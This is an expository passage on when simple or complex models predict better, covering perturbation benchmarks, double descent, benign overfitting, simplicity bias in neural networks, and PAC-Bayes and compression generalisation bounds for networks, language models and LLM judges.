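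Developers are now expected to compare their models with simple ones. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025), for example, uses the linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues as a benchmark. Simple methods also still do well on related tasks. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports this on four datasets for predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

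The more complex model predicted better in a comparison by Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues (2025). *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a neural network that learns from many perturbation experiments at once, including chemical and genetic ones. It predicted the results of unseen experiments better than GEARS, CPA, two foundation models, and models that combined existing gene descriptions with CatBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees.

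The network probably did better because it was trained on pooled perturbation experiments, the same kind of data that gave the linear model its advantage. However, the simplest method it was compared with was the assumption of no change. The comparison left out the mean and the linear model, so it doesn't show whether the network would beat those too.

### When a complex model is needed

For other problems, the case for complex models is much stronger. In 1993 Holte gave protein structure as the best-known example of a problem too hard for very simple rules, and highly complex neural networks now predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues use this success and recent progress in climate forecasting to argue that complex models are sometimes essential to science.

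Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or variables, or because it is inflexible and fits only a narrow range of possible data. The two often go together but don't have to. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrons, has many theoretical components but is inflexible, because it makes extremely precise predictions. For prediction, they are mainly concerned with flexibility, which is what the VC dimension measures.

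On one view, a constraint on a model improves predictions if the assumption behind it is reliable and worsens them if it is wrong. It is reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect if most such drugs have none. The same assumption about the side effects of aspirin would be a mistake, because aspirin has known effects on the body. When researchers predict which offenders will commit another crime, or what will happen to families in difficulty, there is little evidence that complex models do better than models with a few important variables. But many psychological results depend on the people, the place and the time, and a model that leaves these out can predict badly.

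This agrees with the comparisons on genes and trees. The additive rule was a constraint that happened to be nearly true, but the one-attribute rule for chess positions was badly wrong.

Dubova and colleagues also question the usual advice to simplify when data are few or noisy. They give two alternatives. One is a model with far more parameters than data points, which sometimes predicts well even though it fits the noise (see "When a model fits the noise and still predicts well"). The other is to combine several models instead of choosing one, as climate scientists do when they average forecasts from different research groups. Neither is a general rule, and the degree-9 curve for the spring fits its data exactly but predicts badly.

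Scientists usually start with a simple model and add to it when the data require it. Dubova and colleagues suggest that, when little is known about a subject, it can be better to fit a complex model first and then compress it into a simpler one. They cite studies in which the compressed model was as accurate as the complex one, while a simple model fitted directly to the data was less accurate.

Generalisation theory suggests one reason why training a simple model on a complex model's labels can work. A good complex model can label as many new inputs as needed, so the simple model learns from a larger and less noisy sample than the original one. The simple model then has a lower estimation error, although it can still learn the complex model's mistakes.

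Psychologists used a similar approach on the Moral Machine data, a collection of about 40 million human decisions about moral dilemmas. They fitted a complex machine-learning model to find out how much structure the data contained, then used it to improve simpler models based on psychological theory. With that much data, a flexible model can estimate many small effects accurately, which would not be possible with a survey of a few hundred people.

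## When a model fits the noise and still predicts well

In the spring example, fitting the measurement noise made predictions worse. Large neural networks seem to contradict this, because engineers often train them until the training error is almost zero, even when some labels are wrong, and the networks still predict new cases well. Fitting the training data exactly, including its noise, is called interpolation. If interpolation can be harmless, an exact fit alone doesn't show that a model will predict badly.

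### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard collection of photographs with random ones, leaving no pattern to learn. Popular network designs still matched the training labels almost perfectly. When trained on the original labels, the same designs had low error on both the training photographs and new ones.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the theory had trouble with this. Networks have far more parameters than training cases, so bounds based on VC dimension give no useful limit on their error on new cases. Networks can also match random labels, which a method confined to a small set of rules can't do, because few of the possible labellings agree with any rule in the set. This counts against the natural reply that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of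 what a network can represent.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of regularisation: training on altered copies of the photographs, shrinking the weights (the network's parameters) at each step, and disabling random parts of the network during training. Accuracy on new photographs fell only slightly, so regularisation, which gives up some training fit, was not the main reason the networks predicted well. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, note that the networks predicted reasonably well even when a significant share of the labels was wrong.

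If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, a rule with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 points between training error and true risk, however much data there is. A bound of 15% on this gap would still be informative when 10% is unavoidable, so Sterkenburg and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that such bounds are vacuous for interpolating models. But such a model's training error no longer indicates how well it predicts.

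### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal made neural networks, decision trees and other models larger and measured their error on new data. The error first fell and then rose, as textbooks describe. It peaked around the size at which a model was just large enough to fit every training case, then fell again as the model grew further, often below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent, although others had noticed the peak decades earlier.

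Linear regression shows the same pattern and is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose there are n training cases, each with p features, which are input variables such as blood pressure or age. The features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The outcome is the sum of each feature times its true coefficient, plus noise with variance σ².

The signal strength S is the sum of the squared true coefficients. The excess risk of a fitted rule is its true risk minus σ². Because the features are independent with variance 1, the excess risk equals the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients. A rule that always predicts the average outcome has an excess risk of S.

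With fewer features than cases, least squares has one solution, and only noise makes it differ from the truth:

1. The values of one feature form a column of n numbers. The other p − 1 columns can reproduce part of it, and only the rest helps to estimate the feature's coefficient. If the rest has squared length L, the coefficient has variance σ²/L.
2. The other columns use up p − 1 of the n dimensions, so L is a sum of n − p + 1 squared standard normal variables. The average of 1/L is then 1/(n − p − 1).
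3. Adding up the p coefficients gives an excess risk of σ²p/(n − p − 1).

With more features than cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks, finds this solution in linear regression if it starts near zero. Its error has two parts:

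1. The noise part follows from the same calculation with cases and features exchanged, which gives σ²n/(p − n − 1).
2. The smallest solution lies in the n-dimensional space that the training cases span. That space has a random direction, so on average it contains a share n/p of the squared length of the true coefficients. The method misses the rest, which adds S(1 − n/p).

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves these formulas and shows that the expected error is infinite from p = n − 1 to p = n + 1. The table below gives the results for n = 100, σ² = 1 and S = 1. Each row is a separate problem in which all p features matter.

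| Features | Noise term | Signal term | Excess risk | Excess risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The noise term peaks where the number of features equals the number of cases. At that point, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly. Some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample, so matching the noise along them requires very large coefficients. With 1,000 features, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the set with the smallest overall size spreads the noise thinly across all the features.

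The signal term keeps the model with 1,000 features from predicting well. With a hundred cases, the model recovers only a tenth of the squared length of the true coefficients, so its excess risk would be 0.90 even without noise. Noise makes the model slightly worse than a rule that ignores the features, which has an excess risk of 1.

The last column shows ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the squared training errors. The multiple that predicts best here is pσ²/S. With this penalty the peak disappears, and giving up some training fit improves prediction in every row. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found the same disappearance more generally. The rise in error before the second descent therefore comes largely from fitting without a penalty.

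Unlike the table, Belkin and colleagues show how error changes as they add features to a model of one fixed problem. They consider 40 cases and 100 features, with S = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and add the features in random order. The expected squared error on new cases, noise included, is 1.04 with no features, infinite around 40 and 0.67 with all 100, the lowest for any model size.

However, if the squared coefficients fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, someone who knew the features' order of importance could use only the top 14 and, by the same formulas, get an error of about 0.12. Double descent makes the largest model the best choice only for people who don't know which features matter most.

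### Where the noise can go

Bartlett and colleagues worked out when, in linear regression, the exact fit with the smallest coefficients predicts nearly as well as the best possible rule. This requires a few high-variance features that carry the signal and a very large number of low-variance features that absorb the noise.

Suppose there are 100 cases, and five features with variance 1 determine the outcome except for noise with σ² = 1. Add 100,000 irrelevant features, each with variance 1/100,000. Together, the irrelevant features act like a fingerprint for each case. The overlap between two fingerprints is the sum of the products of their matching features. It is about 1 between a fingerprint and itself, and typically about 0.003 between the fingerprints of two different cases.

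The smallest exact fit first fits the five important features almost as ordinary least squares would. It then uses the fingerprints to fit the remaining residuals. If a training case has a residual of 2, the model adds 2 to its prediction for that case but changes its prediction for any other case by only about 0.006, up or down. All 100 corrections together add about 0.001 to the expected squared error on a new case.

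The model that fits the noise has an excess risk of about 0.053, the same as least squares on the five features alone. It has no training error, while the five-feature model has an average squared residual of 0.95. The model that fits the noise is the linear version of the papaya rule that makes an exception only in a tiny region around each mislabelled papaya.

The number of small features is crucial. With only 95 of them, there would be exactly 100 features for 100 cases, and the expected error would be infinite however small their variances were. Apart from constant factors, Bartlett and colleagues' formula for the damage done by noise is

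σ²(k/n + n/R)

Here k is the number of important directions and R is the effective number of unimportant ones, which equals their actual number when their variances are equal. In the example, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.001. The total variance of the unimportant directions must also be small compared with n, or they would distort the estimates of the important coefficients.

These conditions are demanding. With infinitely many features whose variances are fixed, the variances must fall at almost exactly one rate. With a large but finite number of features, many more patterns of variances meet the conditions. Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because the features in those networks don't meet its independence assumption.

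### Problems that require fitting below the noise level

In the fingerprint example, fitting the noise neither harms nor helps prediction. But Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, found problems in which any method that leaves residuals as large as the noise predicts worse than the best possible method.

In linear regression with more features than cases and little noise, the best method is ridge regression. If σ² is the noise variance, its average squared training residual is proportional to σ⁴, which is far smaller than σ² when σ² is small. A method whose training error is above some multiple of σ⁴ predicts worse than ridge regression, by an amount that grows at least in proportion to its training error.

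A simplified case shows where σ⁴ comes from. Suppose there are so many features that each case gives almost no information about the others. Each outcome is the sum of a signal with variance 1 and noise with variance σ², say 0.01, and only these variances help to separate the two. The best guess is that 1/101 of the outcome is noise. Leaving that share unfitted gives an average squared residual of about 0.0001, or σ⁴. If a method left residuals as large as the noise, those residuals would be mostly signal.

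With twice as many features as cases, S = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the formulas give these results for large samples:

| Fit | Average squared residual | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression with the best penalty | 0.0002 | 0.5096 |
| Smallest exact fit | 0 | 0.5100 |
| Ridge regression with residuals at the noise level | 0.01 | 0.521 |

Stopping at the noise level, as the discrepancy principle recommends, gives a prediction error about 0.011 higher than the best fit here, a difference larger than the noise variance. Fitting the data exactly gives an error only 0.0004 higher, though the best fit is still not exact. All three methods miss half the signal, so the differences between them are small compared with the error they share.

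The spring is different because the student has more readings than parameters. A curve with five parameters can't pass through all ten readings, so the gaps between the curve and the readings reveal the noise. When there are more features than cases, there are no extra cases to reveal the noise this way.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that low noise may also explain the success of interpolation on popular benchmarks. The makers of some image collections leave out pictures whose labels people disagreed about, which reduces the noise. Cheng and colleagues' results become uninformative when the variances of the features differ enormously, and they cover squared error, not yes-or-no labels.

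In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) analysed a wider range of problems to find when fitting far below the noise level is necessary. They mainly studied kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features computed from the inputs. Some very wide neural networks behave like kernel ridge regression.

Suppose the features are ranked by variance, and the variance of the i-th is proportional to 1/i^α. Suppose also that the part of the true function that depends on the i-th feature has a size proportional to 1/i^β. A large β means that the function depends mostly on the high-variance features, which the method learns first. With plenty of data, the best penalty is zero, and exact fitting is necessary for the best predictions, if and only if

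relative noise ≤ (β − α) / (α(α − 1))

The relative noise is the noise variance divided by the error an exact fit would make without noise. For α = 2 and β = 3, the limit is 0.5. If β is smaller than α, some penalty is always best, but the training error should still be lower than the error on new data. With α = 2, β = 1.5 and no noise, the best training error is about 11% of the error on new data.

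Simon and colleagues tested this on three standard image collections: handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs of objects. In all three, the best predictions came from fitting the training data almost exactly. When they added noise to the labels, the model that predicted best no longer had zero training error, as their formula for the error predicts. The formula rests on an approximation they didn't derive rigorously, but it matched these experiments closely.

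Whether noise is low enough for an exact fit to predict best also depends on the amount of data. With more data, the error that an exact fit would make without noise shrinks, while the noise in each label usually stays the same. The noise therefore grows relative to that error, and beyond some sample size a model predicts better if it doesn't fit all of the noise. Interpolation is most likely to be the best choice when noise is low and data are scarce for the problem.

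### Counting effective parameters

One reply to double descent is that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of complexity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the 2019 experiments on trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression. It found that in each case the second descent began exactly where the method of enlarging the model changed.

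The experiment with trees shows this clearly. The 2019 study gave a single tree more and more leaves until it fitted the 10,000 training images. The tree couldn't grow any further, so the study then added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Averaging reduces the effect of noise, so the error fell. When Curth and colleagues switched earlier from growing trees to averaging them, the peak moved or disappeared.

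Linear regression changes in a similar way when the number of features, p, reaches the number of training examples, n. Curth and colleagues prove that the exact fit with the smallest coefficients is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit to n new features, each a combination of the original ones. Beyond p = n, adding features improves these combinations but doesn't increase the number of fitted coefficients.

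They then count effective parameters, which measure how strongly predictions depend on individual training outcomes. In linear regression, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. One such count is n times the average sum of the squared weights. At the training inputs of an ordinary least-squares fit, it gives exactly p. At new inputs, it is n times the noise term divided by σ², so for the 100 cases above:

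| Features | Effective parameters at new inputs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 11 |

By this count, the exact fit with 1,000 features is about as simple as least squares with 10. When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against effective parameters, the double descent curves became traditional U-shaped curves.

This removes the conflict with the idea that complexity reduces accuracy, but a count based on how strongly predictions respond to noise will naturally rise and fall with the damage that noise does. The count also depends on the fitting method and the training inputs, so it can't be determined from the size of the model alone. It doesn't measure the signal term either, and the fit with 1,000 features predicts badly despite having few effective parameters. Curth and colleagues didn't apply the argument to deep neural networks.

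### A bias towards simple functions

Usually, an enormous number of functions fit a training set perfectly, and most of them predict badly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that networks find functions that predict well because they strongly favour simple ones.

The experiment used functions that give a yes or no for each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A function's complexity was measured by estimating how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers. A function that always answers yes is very simple, while a random list can't be shortened.

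Mingard and colleagues then set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. Each extra bit also doubles the number of functions, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. If all functions were equally likely, nearly every draw would produce a complex one.

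To test whether the bias toward simple functions causes good predictions, the researchers weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common. They trained both versions to zero error on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias predicted much worse when the true function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A method that chose at random among all functions fitting the 64 training cases did no better than guessing.

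Another test allowed only functions up to a maximum complexity. The error of the method without a bias grew steadily as this maximum rose above the complexity of the true function. The network with the strong bias rarely learned the more complex functions, so its error hardly changed.

The labels in these experiments had no noise. The results help explain how a very flexible model can end up with a good function when many functions fit the training data exactly, but they don't show that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

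Having too many parameters doesn't produce this bias by itself. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum post, contrasts a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points with a network of 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The network predicts well and the polynomial probably won't. The post describes how a polynomial's coefficients could be written as products of parameters so that the redundant parameters favour complicated curves. A commenter questioned the specific example but agreed that such models exist, and objected that singular learning theory measures how complex a function is for a given model, not how complex it is in itself.

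Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects small weights with simplicity more exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision, Musat proves that the smallest total size of the weights needed to compute a complex function is proportional to K/log₂K. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would take roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size.

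Penalising large weights in such networks therefore amounts to looking for short programs. But the theorem is about the best possible solution, which training may not find. Musat found that choosing the weights of very large networks independently at random doesn't reproduce the preference for short programs. In the limit, either networks with small weights almost never occur or almost all the networks give no output.

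### The missing proof for individual models

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may be biased toward simple functions, but they object to presenting this as an explanation by Occam's razor. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of hypotheses, while the new explanations concern the simplicity of a single function, such as one with small weights or a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this second kind of simplicity.

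The new explanations have three steps: the training method favours some exact fits over others, the fits it favours are simple functions, and simple functions predict well. Much of the research supports the first two steps. The third is an assumption about the problem, and calling the favoured functions simple can make it look like an established principle. How simple a single function is also depends on the language used to describe it, as the papaya rectangle showed.

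The Occam bound can fill the gap with a useful guarantee only if some function that fits the data has a short description in the code chosen beforehand. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about bounds based on compressing networks, which are the subject of "Counting complexity in bits for large neural networks".

This is a fair objection to the claim that the explanation is complete, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know why a particular network predicts well. When Mingard and colleagues changed the bias, predictions got worse on simple targets, which is evidence that the match between network and problem matters. Why so many real problems match is still unexplained.

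Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three answers. The first is that the world is simple, a claim they think is too strong to accept in general. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The third is that a bias towards simplicity suits particular fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but less suitable for data in tables, such as hospital records.

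## Counting complexity in bits for large neural networks

Writing down every parameter of a neural network gives a description far too long for the Occam bound to be useful. A network with 471,000 parameters takes 471,000 bits even at one bit each. If it was trained on 55,000 images, that is more than eight bits per image, and the bound becomes useless at about one bit per image. Since 2017, researchers have found much shorter descriptions, usually by accepting a slightly worse fit to the training data.

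### Charging a model for its improbability

Most of this work uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. They start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each model that training might produce and is fixed before anyone sees the data. These probabilities serve the same purpose as the shares of the failure probability in the Occam bound. The penalty is larger the less probable the chosen model was under the prior. A model with prior probability 1/2^L counts as L bits, the same as a model with an L-bit codeword.

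PAC-Bayes bounds also apply when we draw a model at random from a group for each prediction. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,024 models. Picking out one of them takes 10 bits. If 256 of them do about equally well, narrowing the choice to that group takes only 2 bits, because it is a quarter of the whole.

In general, the cost of moving from the prior P to a chosen distribution Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, measured in nats. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

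D(T, R) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Here T and R are the average training error and average true risk of models drawn from Q, and m is the number of training cases. D is the quantity from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, T ln(T/R) + (1 − T) ln((1 − T)/(1 − R)). The limit on true risk is the largest R that satisfies the inequality.

The prior can be a language model. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for the best prompt (written instruction) for detecting hate speech in online comments with a language model. Each possible prompt is a hypothesis, and its prior probability is the probability a language model assigns to its text. Searching for accuracy alone produced a long, legalistic question, about 120 bits long under this prior. Searching for the lowest error bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which is about 25 bits long.

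| Prompt | Training error | Error on new comments | Limit on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long question | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |

A bound is vacuous if it only gives a limit we already knew. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the limit of 163% is vacuous. The two limits differ partly because the search tried the long prompt on fewer comments. With 160 comments for each, the limit is 95% for the long prompt and 47% for the short one. Even 47% is hardly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The short prompt also did better on new comments, but a difference of three points on one data set is weak evidence.

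### Networks with noisy weights

In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with only two hidden units. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) extended the idea to networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights. These networks classified 55,000 images of handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. For the network with 471,000 parameters, the tightest known upper limit on the VC dimension was 26 million, so a bound based on it would be vacuous.

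Their method has four steps:

1. Choose random starting weights, and take as the prior a normal distribution centred on them.
2. Train the network in the usual way.
3. Replace each trained weight with a normal distribution around it. Adjust the centres and widths to make the sum of training error and penalty as small as possible.
4. Draw new weights from these distributions for every prediction.

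Wider distributions cost less, just as the group of 256 models cost less than a single one. But if they are too wide, the network makes more mistakes. The table gives the results for true labels and for labels assigned at random:

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the ordinary network | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Its error on new images | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error with noisy weights | 2.8% | 11.2% |
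| Error on new images with noisy weights | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| Cost under the prior | 7,400 bits | 290,000 bits |
| Limit on true risk | 16.1% | vacuous |

With true labels, the complexity is 5,144 nats, or about 0.094 per image. The largest R that keeps D(0.028, R) at or below 0.094 is 0.161. The network that learned random labels has a complexity of more than five bits per image, so the method correctly gives it no guarantee, even though its ordinary version fits the training data almost perfectly. Six networks trained on true labels, with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, had limits between 16% and 22%.

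The noise raised the error on new images from 1.8% to 3.4%, but it let Dziugaite and Roy calculate a guarantee that they could not calculate for the ordinary network. Testing on images held out from training would have given a much better guarantee, an upper limit of about 3% on the error. Their result is valuable because it links the network's success to a property they could measure, that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well.

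A network is easier to compress if its weights can vary without harm. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, for example, one decimal digit is enough to store it. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues developed the compression approach in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They found that networks trained on structured data can be compressed much more than previously shown, and argued that compression alone can explain many aspects of how well networks predict.

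### Language models with four bits per parameter

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token equal probability results in a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, so an upper bound on the loss that is higher than this is vacuous.

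The standard theory assumes independent examples, but tokens in the same document aren't independent. Lotfi and colleagues' first bounds for language models therefore treated each document as one example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so these bounds required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their predictions.

A later approach compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the text before it, which allows the tokens to depend on one another. But the guarantee is narrower, because it covers only new continuations of passages in the training data, not new passages.

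Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved this kind of bound. Apart from two smaller terms, it is

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The two smaller terms cover the variation in the loss and the accuracy lost by compressing the model.

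They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The penalty then depends mainly on how many bits each parameter takes:

| Bits per parameter | C ln V + √(2C), in nats per token |
|---|---|
| 32 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 |

At 32 bits per parameter, the bound is vacuous even if the training loss is zero. Rounding every parameter to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits each, raises the training loss by a fraction of a nat but lowers the penalty by more than 11 nats.

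Finzi and colleagues put the whole penalty at about 1.8 nats for a typical model with 3 bits per parameter and a training loss of about 2. This limits the true loss to about 3.8, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of at least 2%, compared with 14% on the training data and 0.002% for random guessing. The model probably predicts much better than this guarantee, but the guarantee is still far better than random guessing.

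They tested the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They left out the largest because it didn't compress properly. The bound on the true loss improved with size, but largely because the training loss fell. The two main penalty terms stayed the same because the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter were fixed. Storing the parameters directly therefore couldn't be used to tell whether larger models are simpler relative to their data.

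### Requential coding

We can also describe a model by encoding its training data. In prequential coding, a sender compresses text with a model while training the model on that text. The receiver trains an identical copy while decoding the text. The length of the message doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but the message must specify the exact text, including details no model could predict. In one test of a model with 100 million parameters, the message was longer than the parameters themselves at 32 bits each.

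Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, removed most of this cost in July 2026. Their method trains a student model on text that the student itself generates, and a teacher model chooses which text:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained student and the same random number generator. Both can therefore produce the same numbered list of candidate texts from the student.
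2. The sender also has a teacher, usually a model of the same design that trains on real text. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen texts follow the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that text, and the process repeats.

The numbers completely describe the trained student, so the receiver never needs the teacher. Each round takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is now the teacher's distribution over texts and P is the student's. If the two distributions agree, the sender can use the first candidate, and the message is very short.

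Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 90% to "tea" as the next word and 10% to "coffee", while the student assigns 85% and 15%. Recording which word came next takes 0.48 bits on average with a code based on the student's probabilities. Recording only the teacher's influence takes about 0.016 bits. Each message also needs a small, fixed number of extra bits, which is negligible because a message covers more than 100,000 tokens.

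Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without transmitting any models, because finding the right candidates would take impossibly long. This doesn't weaken the bound, which only requires that the code exists.

With 20 training tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and larger models need fewer bits per parameter. The resulting upper limits on the true loss were lower than those for 4-bit models, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding to 4 bits did not increase the loss. For a 247-million-parameter model that predicts text one character at a time, the penalty was 0.26 nats, compared with a loss of 4.6 nats for random guessing.

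Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, across a roughly hundredfold range of parameter counts. Larger ensembles, which average the predictions of up to eight models, did too. Ranking all of these models by parameter count would give the opposite order. Part of the advantage comes from computing power, since the receiver does more work to reconstruct a larger model.

Another experiment trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the student's description grew with every pass, and the penalty rose faster than the loss fell. The upper bound on the true loss was lowest after about one pass. This doesn't prove that the model predicted best at that point. The code also counts information that the model learned early and later forgot, so the bound may favour stopping too soon.

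The code measures simplicity relative to the student's design and training method, so a model counts as simple if the student can learn it from little outside information. This gives trained networks a short description in a code fixed in advance, which Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing from explanations based on simplicity. The code doesn't explain why ordinary text has patterns that such networks can learn from so little information.

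### From the compressed model to the original

These guarantees cover only the simplified model, meaning the network with noisy weights, the 4-bit model or the student. Requential coding encodes the student but not the teacher, whose true risk could in principle be much higher.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) extends the guarantee to the original network. For classification, the original can be wrong only if the simplified model is also wrong or the two disagree. The original's true risk is therefore at most the simplified model's true risk plus the probability that they disagree. Estimating that probability requires only unlabeled inputs that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training.

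Suppose the simplified model's true risk is at most 12%, and it disagrees with the original model on 300 of 10,000 new inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, their true rate of disagreement is at most 4.2%, so the original's true risk is at most 12% + 4.2% = 16.2%. If each of the first two limits holds with 95% probability, both hold with at least 90% probability. The limit on the original's risk is useful only if the two models rarely disagree.

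### Training with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems and receives a reward when a program confirms its answer, for example by running code the model wrote. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) calculates bounds for a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way.

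The 4 billion parameters were fixed before this training began, so only the change to them counts toward the description length. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with a large adapter, a set of added parameters that modifies a frozen model. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher using an adapter of only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. A standard adapter gave a vacuous bound.

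Their formula gives these penalties, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Task | Training prompts | Description of the adapter | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the model's measured accuracy before this training, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising answers to the training problems.

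The bound assumes that the training prompts are independent draws from one source and that prompts in later use come from the same source. The randomness in sampling answers must also be independent across attempts. The steps of a single answer can depend on one another, because each whole attempt counts as one result.

The original model must also not have learned from the same prompts, because it is part of the prior. This is harder to check, since public mathematics problems may well have been in its earlier training data.

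A fresh test on 4,096 prompts would give a penalty of only 1.9 points and would also work for the more accurate teacher. The compression bound is more useful for showing that a small change to a model can account for most of the improvement.

### Language models as judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner applied similar bounds to models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. In November 2026 they reported results for five judges with up to 8 billion parameters, on four data sets of 792 to 300,567 labelled examples.

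One of the smallest adapters from Lamb and colleagues, for a judge with 32 layers, has a single 2-bit number per layer, for a total of 64 bits. Earlier methods also stored a 16-bit scale for each layer, which added 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues used one 16-bit scale for the whole model, which cut the total from 576 bits to 80.

On the largest data set, BeaverTails, standard adapters took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and their guaranteed limit on error was 100%. The simplest adapters had an error rate on test data 2.1 to 6.7 points higher, but their limits were 16.9% to 22.6%. As with the noisy digit networks, the simpler models had better guarantees but predicted slightly worse.

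The bound assumes that the examples are independent prompt-response pairs from the same source as the pairs the judge will evaluate in use. The model that writes the responses, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts must therefore stay fixed. If any of these change, the bound must be recalculated on new data. Like the bound for verifiable rewards, it also requires that the original judge wasn't trained on the same examples.

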